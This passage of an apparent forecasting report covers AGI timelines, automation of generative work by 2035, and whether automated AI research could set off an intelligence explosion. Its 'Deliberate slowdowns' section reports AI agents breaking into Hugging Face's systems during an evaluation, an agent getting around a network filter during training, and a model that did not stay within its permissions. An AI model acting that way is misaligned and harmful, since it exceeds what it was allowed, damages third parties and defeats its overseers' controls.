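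Missing abilities therefore mainly widen the range of plausible dates for AGI. They move the median far only for someone who, like LeCun, thinks most of the field is working on the wrong thing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also lists continual learning and world models as missing, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, but he gives AGI about a 50% chance by 2030. The best test would be to put an AI system in an ordinary job for six months, without its developer retraining it, and see whether it improved as much as a new employee would.

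### The cost of further scaling

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues that AI companies are running out of cheap ways to turn computing power into better models. A company can use more computing power to train a model on text and other data (pretraining), to train it on problems with checkable answers (reinforcement learning), or to run it for longer each time someone uses it (inference).

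In October 2025, Ord used charts published by OpenAI to compare the returns from inference and reinforcement learning. Raising a model's score on a mathematics exam from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much inference. He estimated that the same gain from reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much computing power. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as the last. He made an educated guess that a similar jump from reinforcement learning alone would take a million times as much computing power.

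Scaling up reinforcement learning had seemed to take little extra compute because companies had started with so little reinforcement learning. If pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning uses R units, the total is 1 + R. Raising R from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the total by only 9%, while raising it from 1 to 10 multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had already reached an R of about 1 in July 2025.

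If Ord is right, more of the progress will have to come from inference, which costs money every time someone uses the model. This affects automation as well as AGI's arrival date, since a system that runs for hours on a task may cost more than the person it would replace. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises another of his findings, that the cost of running AI agents may be growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

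Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already do. But it points out that the price of any given level of ability falls quickly, so work that is too expensive for AI one year may be affordable a few years later. It also calls the evidence on reinforcement learning thin and says companies have probably made such training much more efficient since the models Ord studied. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model tasks that it could not do before, however long it thought.

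In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord said he expected progress to slow appreciably only from 2027, so rapid progress in 2026 does not refute him. He also said that METR's time horizons might keep growing partly because companies were spending more on inference, which a test that ignores cost would not reveal. A better test of his argument is whether models keep improving at the same cost per task.

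#### Power, chips, data and money

Epoch AI concluded in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that physical limits would probably allow a company to carry out a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by 2030, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Electricity would be the tightest limit, followed by the supply of chips. Reaching that size would mean nearly quadrupling the largest run every year from 2023 to 2030, so by this estimate physical limits need not slow growth before then.

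Companies would still have to pay to develop AGI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. They think progress could plausibly slow by 2030 because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

Spending on computing power can't grow at recent rates for much longer. If a company spent $100 billion a year and tripled the amount every year, within seven years it would be spending more than the world's current annual output. Growth in computing power will therefore probably slow by the early 2030s, unless AI has made the world economy much larger by then.

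A slowdown would make the median arrival date later, but perhaps not by much. If METR's time horizon doubled every seven months until the end of 2027 and every 14 months after that, a one-year horizon at 50% success would arrive in August 2032 instead of April 2030. If the doubling time went from four months to eight on the same date, it would arrive in February 2029 instead of July 2028. The second delay is shorter because the slowdown would start only months before the horizon was due. A slowdown matters most if AGI needs a horizon much longer than one year, because each further doubling would take longer. The slowdown therefore makes an arrival in the 2040s or later more likely.

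### Whole jobs and Erdil's multi-decade case

Success on a test can overstate how well AI would do a job, because a job combines many abilities and one weak ability can spoil the result. If a job requires ten abilities and AI succeeds with each 95% of the time, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time (assuming the failures are independent). Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count objects in a picture or recover from basic errors in a long piece of work.

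Ege Erdil makes the most detailed case for later dates in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). His median estimate is that remote work will be fully automated in about 20 years, around 2045. He expects AI to become slower and more expensive as people ask it to act by itself, work with images and sound as well as text, and keep track of long tasks. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation. Erdil estimates that they are less than ten times faster at longer research tasks, such as those OpenAI's Deep Research does.

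#### His revenue calculation

No test measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, so Erdil extrapolates Nvidia's revenue instead. Americans who could work from home together earn about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States accounts for about a quarter of the world economy, so he multiplies by four to get roughly $30 trillion worldwide. He lowers this to $20 trillion because fewer jobs elsewhere can be done remotely, and assumes that AI will do all remote work when Nvidia's yearly revenue reaches that level.

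Extrapolating Nvidia's exponential growth puts AGI seven or eight years away. Erdil thinks growth will slow, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. He expects the growth rate to fall by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings would then take about 26 years instead of seven, because each would take about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

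Nvidia has not slowed in that way so far. When Erdil wrote, its annualized revenue had been rising by about $20 billion a quarter. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) reports that revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was 106% higher than a year earlier, so annualized revenue rose by an average of about $50 billion a quarter over that year. One good year does not disprove a forecast that covers decades, and the internet companies had ten good years before they slowed. But Erdil's case for a median of 2045 instead of the early 2030s depends on a slowdown that has not happened yet.

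#### His computing calculation

Erdil also estimates how much computing power AI would need to do all remote work. He assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the human brains it replaces, and that each brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. By that measure, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 were equivalent to about four million people. If prices keep falling at the present rate, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains in 20 years.

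This is better evidence about how much work AI will be doing than about when AGI will arrive. Under LEAP's definition, AGI has arrived once one commercially available system meets the standard, even if there is too little computing power for everyone to use it. Erdil could therefore be right about 2045 even if AGI by that definition arrived ten years earlier.

#### The reply from people with short timelines

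Researchers such as Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can set off rapid progress without mastering every job, because once it is good enough at AI research, it can help develop the abilities it still lacks. Erdil answers that a researcher's job is about as messy as other remote work, so AI will not master it much earlier, and that research also needs computing power for experiments.

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI. This is evidence for short timelines, since AI was speeding up research well before it could do most office jobs. But a doubling is far less than the tenfold acceleration that Erdil considers unlikely.

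Evidence from customers is mixed too. Patel has written that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thought the results of AI Digest's 2025 forecasting survey largely supported this view, but acknowledged that AI companies' unexpectedly high revenue might be a counterexample.

In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 debate with Kokotajlo and Cotra, Erdil's median was 40 years for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs, compared with 13 years for Cotra and four for Kokotajlo. By April 2025 Erdil had halved his estimate, though for a slightly different milestone. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives a later median for him, 2055–2060, but that is for American economic growth above 5% a year.

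Even in 2025 he gave a 30% chance that AI would do all remote work within ten years. LEAP's median expert gives less than a 20% chance of AGI by 2035, even though LEAP's milestone is easier to reach. So one of the best-known advocates of long timelines thinks early AGI is more likely than a typical expert on the panel does. His argument would make someone's median estimate later only if they started with the dates common at AI companies.

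Sarma and colleagues suggest that people with long timelines should reconsider if AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself or automates more than half of AI research. Neither would fully address Erdil's doubt that software is a good guide to other work. He would have more reason to reconsider if AI could do a whole non-programming job, such as running a company's accounts for a year.

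### Deliberate slowdowns

OpenAI repeatedly interrupted its work in 2026. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September, another agent got around a network filter during training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as any testing or use in which they operate tools.

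OpenAI also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed a broader slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

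The American government has refused to force anyone to slow down. Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports the president's promise, made the day he and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

A pause by the leading company delays AGI by no more than its lead over the next company, because AGI arrives when the first developer builds it. The delay may also be shorter than the pause, since new chips keep arriving and researchers can keep planning experiments. The pauses of 2026 might therefore justify moving a median forecast for AGI later by weeks or a few months.

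A binding agreement among all the leading developers, including those in China, could delay AGI by years. Governments would probably have to enforce it, and the American government's position makes that unlikely for now. Another serious accident could change that position, so the possibility of an agreement mainly widens the range of dates when AGI might arrive. For example, if AGI has a 54% chance of arriving by 2035 without intervention, and there is a one-in-five chance of an agreement that delays it past 2035, the overall chance of AGI by 2035 falls to about 43%.

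Withholding a finished model could delay automation more than it delays AGI's arrival. GPT-6.1 Astra existed when OpenAI shelved it, but OpenAI's customers could not use it. If a company built AGI in 2031 and considered it too dangerous to release until 2034, businesses would have only a year or so to use it before the end of 2035.

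## How much generative work would be automated by 2035 without AGI

Businesses that can't get AGI, because nobody has built it or because its developer won't release it, will keep automating with the AI they can buy. The work they automate this way by 2035 is the no-AGI baseline, and AGI's effect is any automation it adds to that baseline.

Most published forecasts only indirectly address how much generative work would be automated by 2035 without AGI. Economists estimate how much AI will raise output, consultants estimate how many working hours machines could take over, and AI researchers test how well AI does particular tasks. Each approach implies a rough baseline, but these baselines differ widely.

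### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the best-known low estimate in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he circulated in 2024 and later published in a journal. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total factor productivity (TFP) in proportion to that part's size. TFP is the output an economy gets from each combined unit of labour and capital. For example, if AI cuts costs by 10% in tasks that make up 5% of GDP, TFP rises by 0.5%.

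The calculation multiplies three numbers:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × cost saving

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists Acemoglu's inputs. AI could affect 20% of tasks in the United States, and employers would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each task, which is about 14.3% of the total cost because labour is only a little over half of it. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.3% gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years.

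The 2024 draft gave 0.71%, and many people still quote that figure. Acemoglu thought his result might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder tasks reduced the draft's estimate to less than 0.53%. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects TFP in American business to grow by about 1.1% a year, so on Acemoglu's figures a decade of AI would add about as much as seven months of growth at that rate.

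The 4.6% is a share of all work, including bricklaying and nursing. Nearly all the work people do with generative AI falls within the exposed 20%, so the relevant baseline for the claim is 23% of that exposed work.

#### Which inputs have aged

The 20% comes from ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could do. Acemoglu counted only the top two groups, in which AI could do at least 90% of the task. In his projection for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Arnon also counted the group in which AI could do 50% to 90% and gave more weight to the group just below full automation. He got 40% from the same ratings, before allowing for any improvement in AI.

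Two later estimates are close to his. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a report from the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates that software could in theory automate 44% of American working hours. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that about 80% of working time is exposed to either robots or language models. Since 34% is exposed to robots, at least 46% must be exposed to language models.

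The 23% figure is the weakest input because it comes from a study of computer vision, the technology that lets machines interpret images. A company may have to develop a vision system for a single task, while the same language model can draft letters, summarise contracts and check invoices. Spreading the cost over many tasks makes more of them worth automating, so 23% is probably too low for generative AI.

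The 27% figure is also out of date. Early studies of generative AI mostly measured how much faster people worked with an assistant. Arnon lists studies that found gains of 8% to 56%, the largest in a programming exercise. A system that did the whole task by itself could save almost all of the labour cost.

| Input doubled | Share of all tasks affected | Share of exposed tasks affected | TFP gain over ten years |
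|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 23% | 0.66% |
| Exposed share, to 40% | 9.2% | 23% | 1.3% |
| Share worth automating, to 46% | 9.2% | 46% | 1.3% |
| Cost saving, to about 29% | 4.6% | 23% | 1.3% |
| All three | 18.4% | 46% | 5.3% |

The productivity gain is the product of its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the gain. But only the figure borrowed from computer vision changes the baseline for generative work. If AI turns out to affect twice as many tasks, there is twice as much work to automate, but the automated share stays at 23%. Whether 20% or 40% of work is exposed therefore matters a great deal for GDP but hardly at all for the claim.

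### The Penn Wharton projection

Arnon multiplies the same kinds of inputs but also estimates how they change over time. He keeps the 23%, so AI affects a little under 10% of GDP at first. He expects this share to reach about 15% over two decades, as more tasks become worth automating and the most exposed industries outgrow the rest. He also expects labour cost savings to rise from 25% to 40%.

He bases the timetable on the combined adoption curves of personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing, and assumes that businesses will have almost fully adopted generative AI within about 15 years. AI's contribution to productivity growth peaks in 2032, at 0.2 percentage points a year, then shrinks as businesses run out of profitable new uses.

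His estimate that AI will raise output by 1.5% by 2035 is more than twice Acemoglu's, but doubling Acemoglu's exposed share would raise Acemoglu's estimate to 1.3%. Most of the gap therefore comes from reading the same ratings differently, not from disagreeing about how good AI will become.

Arnon's assumptions also imply a baseline for generative work: AI could profitably affect about 30% of the exposed work by 2035. This takes the midpoint of his two figures, about 12.5% of GDP. The actual share would be lower because adoption would be incomplete. The share that AI does in place of people would be lower still, because he counts a task as automated even when AI only helps a person do it faster.

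Exposure varies widely around the average. Arnon puts it at 75.5% of tasks in office and administrative work, 62.6% in computing and 2.6% in cleaning and grounds maintenance. AI could do only about 1% of jobs completely, but he thinks it could do 90% to 99% of the work, with little oversight, in jobs that make up more than a quarter of American employment. If he is right, small improvements well short of AGI could let AI do many jobs completely.

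The US Congressional Budget Office also forecasts a modest effect, with AI adding 0.1 percentage points a year to business productivity growth over the coming decade, or about 1% in total, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). The paper also examines scenarios in which AI adds a further 0.5 or 1 point a year, without saying how likely these are. Acemoglu's calculation with all three inputs doubled gives slightly more than 0.5 points a year, so the 0.5-point scenarios don't require AGI.

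### McKinsey's scenarios

McKinsey forecasts automated hours, which is closer to what the claim is about. In 2023, *The economic potential of generative AI* estimated that half of the time people then spent at work would be automated between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. McKinsey had moved its forecast about a decade earlier because of ChatGPT and its competitors. Its previous range was 2035 to 2070, with a midpoint around 2053.

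McKinsey's consultants broke some 850 occupations into more than 2,100 activities and estimated when machines would be able to do each one. They added time to develop a working product, assumed adoption would start only once the product cost less than local wages, and allowed more time for it to spread. They therefore expect automation to come later in India, for instance, than in the United States, because wages are lower in India.

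The 2045 date is now mainly of historical interest because the consultants made their estimates a few months after GPT-4's release and included all work, even physical work. Generative work should be 50% automated sooner than work in general.

McKinsey's later *Skills reset for the AI age* estimates what share of the hours tied to each skill automation could take over by 2030. In the midpoint scenario, the share is roughly a quarter to a third for most skills. In a faster scenario, it reaches about 60% for the most affected skills. Invoicing and database programming are among the most exposed skills, writing is in the middle, and coaching and negotiation are among the least exposed.

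These figures seem to imply faster automation than the 2023 forecast, which would reach only 16% in 2030 if automation rose in a straight line from zero in 2023 to 50% in 2045. The comparison is rough because the newer figures cover only the United States, where high wages encourage early automation. Yee and colleagues also warn that adoption may take decades. Even so, McKinsey's midpoint for 2030 is about as high as the baseline that Arnon's assumptions imply for 2035.

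### Forecasts that leave out AGI

A no-AGI baseline should come from a model in which AGI can't happen. Acemoglu's and Arnon's calculations qualify because they fix in advance which tasks AI can do, so their results would not change if AI learned every remaining task in 2029. Several estimates from the OECD, the IMF and the European Central Bank also qualify, since they use similar methods. Cunningham reports that Goldman Sachs's 2023 forecast counts only tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, which also excludes AGI.

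McKinsey's scenarios are less suitable as a no-AGI baseline. They assume that machines will match the median person, and later the top quarter of people, in one ability after another. If machines do half of all work by 2030, something many people would call AGI may already exist. Korinek and Suh's model and Epoch AI's GATE model go further by including full automation as a possible outcome, so neither provides such a baseline unless the user turns that outcome off.

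Acemoglu and Arnon leave out not only AGI but also most of the progress that would come before it. If AGI arrives in 2031, the AI of 2030 will presumably be far better than the AI of 2023, so the right baseline for that world is high. Subtracting Arnon's figure from a forecast for a world with AGI would credit AGI with years of ordinary progress.

### Testing AI on office tasks

Tests of current AI are better evidence about that ordinary progress. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest, run at the research group MIT FutureTech. The researchers started with the American government's list of occupational tasks and kept the 63% on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. They then turned these tasks into short written assignments for 41 AI models to complete.

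People with experience in each occupation graded the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A 7 meant the answer was minimally sufficient and a manager would accept it without edits. An 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. The researchers collected more than 60,000 grades on more than 6,000 tasks.

On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to succeed at 88–97% of assignments by 2030, depending on their length, and to match the quality of an average worker's output on 85–96%.

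The projection assumes that the odds of success grow at a constant rate. As the success rate rose from 60% to 70%, the odds rose from 1.5:1 to 2.3:1, or by about 42% a year. At that rate, they would reach about 10.5:1, a 91% success rate, at the start of 2030. Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because computing power may not keep growing so fast. But a slowdown would have a limited effect by 2035. If the odds grew only half as fast after 2025, AI would still succeed at about 84% of these tasks at the start of 2030 and 94% at the end of 2035.

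Progress on these tasks was also gradual. In data from Mertens and colleagues, success rates were only about seven percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long, and newer models improved on short and long tasks alike. In METR's data on software tasks, success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, so a better model can go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. If office work follows the more gradual pattern, AI will get better at nearly all of it before AGI arrives, and less will be left for AGI to change.

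The success rates may well not carry over to a real office. GPT-5 wrote the assignments, and the researchers used it again to check that each one contained all the necessary information and that a language model could complete it. In an office, finding that information is often most of the work. Answers also had to be under 700 words, although the graders estimated that the average engineering assignment would take a person about 21 hours. Many 21-hour jobs produce drawings, spreadsheets or working software, though some produce only a one-page recommendation. Success rates may have varied little with job length partly because the assignments left out much of the work in longer jobs.

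A 70% success rate also doesn't mean that AI could automate 70% of the work. If 30 of every 100 letters are unusable and nobody knows which 30, someone has to read all 100. Mertens and colleagues estimate that in the period they studied, AI reached 80% success only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less.

### Testing AI on whole projects

AI does much worse when it has to deliver a finished project. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 past projects, mostly bought from freelancers on Upwork. They include product designs, architectural plans, animations and data analyses. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's original brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept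 it.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports newer results of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the update to July 2026 and gives 16.1% for Fable 5.

A score of 15.8% is still low, but it has risen much faster than the scores in the MIT study. The odds of success rose about sevenfold in nine months. If they rose as much again over the next nine months, the success rate would reach nearly 60% by spring 2027. Two measurements are too few to establish a trend, and part of the gain came from better software around the models. But the result makes it risky to infer a low baseline for 2035 from AI's failure at most projects today.

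AI does much better on GDPval, OpenAI's test comparing AI's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Mazeika and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI already performed nearly as well as humans on its tasks, which include writing, web research and administration. OpenAI published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, so it is hard to say how much the newest models have improved since then.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks from 55 industries, falls between these results. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate, 45.9%, and GPT-6 Astra's is 42.6%.

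Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, earned 65% of the available marks on average. AI had failed every task in an earlier, smaller attempt by one Epoch AI researcher.

| Test | What AI has to produce | What the score counts | Best result |
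|---|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech | A written answer of up to 700 words | Answers usable without edits | Above 70% (2025) |
| GDPval | A piece of professional work | Comparison with a professional's version | Near parity (2025) |
| Epoch AI's own work | Regular work at a research organisation | Average marks | 65% (October 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | The result of a long professional task | Tasks passed | 45.9% |
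| Remote Labor Index | A complete freelance project | Projects at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% (July 2026) |

#### Why the scores differ so much

Part of the difference comes from how each test scores unfinished work. On Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon earned an average score of 77.4% but passed only 45.9% of the tasks, because it got many of them mostly but not completely right. Partial credit is a reasonable measure of how much AI helps a person, who can finish the job, but the pass rate is a better guide to automation.

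The type of work matters even more. The Remote Labor Index contains a lot of design, video and three-dimensional modelling, where AI has to produce files that look right as well as text that reads well. It was designed to go beyond writing, research and software, which earlier tests had emphasised and which AI already did fairly well. But writing and software are also much of what people use generative AI for, so the index probably understates how much of that work AI can do, though it gives reasonable grounds for caution about images and design.

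Missing information and unfamiliar types of files are more likely to explain the gap between the two tests than failures accumulating across a project's parts. Accumulated failures could produce such a gap. If a project consisted of five parts, and AI had a 70% chance of getting each one right, it would complete the whole project only 17% of the time, close to Fable 5's score. Raising the chance for each part to 91% would raise the success rate for projects to 62%. But if failures accumulated in that way, success should have dropped sharply on longer tasks, and the MIT data show little sign of that.

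Even the hardest of these tests leaves out part of a job. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required dealing with other people. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a similar test. They concluded that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Employees often have to work out what a client needs, whereas a freelancer's client has already decided what to order.

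This objection limits the baseline less than it might seem to, because the claim is about tasks rather than professions. An accountant may keep her job because clients want to talk to her, even if AI does most of her former desk work.

### What the baseline leaves for AGI

Acemoglu's and Arnon's assumptions imply that AI short of AGI will affect roughly 20% to 30% of generative work by the mid-2030s, counting assistance as well as automation. That is probably too low, because it uses a profitability estimate for a different technology and assumes that AI stopped improving around 2023. The MIT trend suggests that AI will be able to do more than 90% of self-contained text tasks by 2035. That is too high for a baseline, because it doesn't account for cost, missing information or the time businesses need to adopt new tools. An estimate anywhere from about 30% to 70% is defensible. Coding and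 customer service are likely to be near the top of that range, and design near the bottom.

The illustration in the first section used a baseline of 40%. The next table shows the results for other baselines under the illustration's early view, a 6% chance of AGI each year. In both, AGI adds 10 percentage points a year after the adoption lag.

| Baseline in 2035 | Expected extra points, 1-year lag | 3-year lag | 6-year lag |
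|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16.8 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 16.2 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 10.8 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 85% | 6.0 | 4.2 | 1.5 |

A higher baseline leaves less work for AGI to automate. With a one-year lag, raising the baseline from 40% to 85% cuts AGI's expected contribution by nearly two-thirds. Lowering it from 40% to 25% adds only 0.6 points to that contribution with a one-year lag and nothing with the longer lags, because 2035 comes before AGI has automated all the work left to it.

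AGI's effect also depends on why people still do the remaining work. If AI can't produce an acceptable animation, AGI by definition could, and an animation studio might switch within months. If AI can already settle refunds but a shop's manager won't let it issue them, AGI would face the same restriction. Acemoglu's estimate is low mainly because most exposed tasks are not worth automating, so AGI would change it only if it were cheap. Scores on the Remote Labor Index are low because AI fails at the work, and AGI would make the most difference to work of that kind. Two forecasters could therefore agree that 40% of generative work would be automated without AGI and still disagree about how much of the other 60% AGI could take over by 2035.

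## Whether AGI would speed up AI research

AGI could take over generative work directly. It could also take over AI research and produce better, cheaper AI, which might then do work that the original AGI did badly or too expensively. People who expect AGI to transform the world within months usually expect it to do so by automating AI research.

### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the case in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, and reasoned as follows:

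1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines would be better designers still, and would design even better ones.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that he assumed one AI could create a second, the second a third, and so on.

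For Good's intelligence explosion to happen, machines must keep improving, and each improvement must not be much harder to find than the last. Suppose each generation of machines does research 10% faster than the one before. If each improvement takes 5% more work than the last, new generations arrive faster and faster. If each takes 30% more work, every generation takes about 18% longer to arrive than the one before, even though machines do all the research and never stop improving.

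AGI is also a lower standard than Good's machine. Under LEAP's definition it has to beat a 90th-percentile professional, and the best researchers at AI companies may be well above that. Running many copies could make up for the difference. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider AI that does research at an expert level and costs about as much to run as today's systems. They estimate that one leading company's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies employ.

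The Centre for the Governance of AI published the paper in September 2026. The paper's 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

### A model of the feedback loop

Economists usually study the question with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an example: between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700. In the model,

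growth rate of A = c × R<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

where R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to more effort. It is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With a λ of 0.5, four times as many researchers would only double the pace. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

If people do all the research, R does not rise just because A does, so progress slows unless companies keep hiring. If AI does all the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives

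growth rate of A = c × A<sup>λ−β</sup>

with a different constant c. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if λ/β exceeds 1. In the examples below, AI does all the research and software quality takes six months to double the first time.

| λ | β | λ/β | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
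| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 21 months | 10 years |

Each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before in the top row, and 15% more in the bottom row. Full automation of research can therefore lead to an explosion or a gradual slowdown, depending on quite small changes in the two exponents.

If the top row is taken literally, A reaches infinity after about 46 months. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that some limit usually slows such growth in finite systems long before then. A useful forecast has to include an estimate of how far progress gets before a limit slows it.

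#### Estimates of λ/β

Chan and colleagues rely on a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which used historical data from three areas of AI research. Its central estimates of λ/β range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if the ratio stayed that high after full automation and nothing else held research back.

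These estimates are the best evidence for an explosion, but they are not very reliable. Chan and colleagues acknowledge limited data, simplified assumptions and substantial uncertainty. Companies hired researchers and bought chips during the same years, so it is hard to tell from the historical record how much progress came from each.

Cunningham and colleagues note that in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. This shows that β is above zero, but it is limited evidence against an explosion, because β is above zero in every row of the table, including the one that accelerates. Those industries also never had a product that could do the research itself.

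### Computing power for experiments

AI research needs at least two inputs, labour and chips to test ideas on. If AI multiplies the labour while the number of chips stays the same, how much research speeds up depends on how well labour can substitute for chips.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A σ near zero means the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses, while a high σ means plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. The table below assumes that labour and computing power start equally important, and AI then increases research labour 100-fold while computing power stays fixed.

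| σ | Increase in total research effort |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 2 | 30-fold |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. With a σ of 0.5, even a billion AI researchers could only double research effort. Once effort is near its ceiling, it stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows whatever the value of λ/β.

If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but acceleration is harder to achieve. In the example, effort then grows only with the square root of A, so progress accelerates only if λ/β exceeds 2. The central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 are all below that threshold.

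Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion. In their alternative model, which allows for experiments that must grow along with the largest AI models, σ is about zero, so a shortage could stop one. The data on research computing and wages were too limited to show which model is right.

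The disagreement is about whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. If a company can test an idea on a model a thousandth of the size, it can run many tests on the chips it already owns. Chan and colleagues report that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but that they may learn little about ever larger models from small experiments.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, write that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing power an experiment needs. A company with a fixed number of chips could then run more experiments each year. This is a good reply to the claim that the number of experiments is fixed, but it fails if useful experiments grow in size as fast as algorithms become more efficient.

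People inside the companies take the shortage of computing power seriously. Pistillo and colleagues cite an interview in which OpenAI researcher Noam Brown was asked to imagine a leading AI company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power. He thought it would probably make less progress than companies make today. His thought experiment reduces computing power instead of adding researchers, so it doesn't give a value for σ, but it suggests that talent is a poor substitute for computing power.

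### Tasks that people still do

Any research task that AI can't do also limits the pace. If people have to do tasks that take up 10% of research time, and AI does everything else instantly, research speeds up only tenfold. Halving the human share to 5% raises the limit to 20-fold, so automating the last few tasks matters most.

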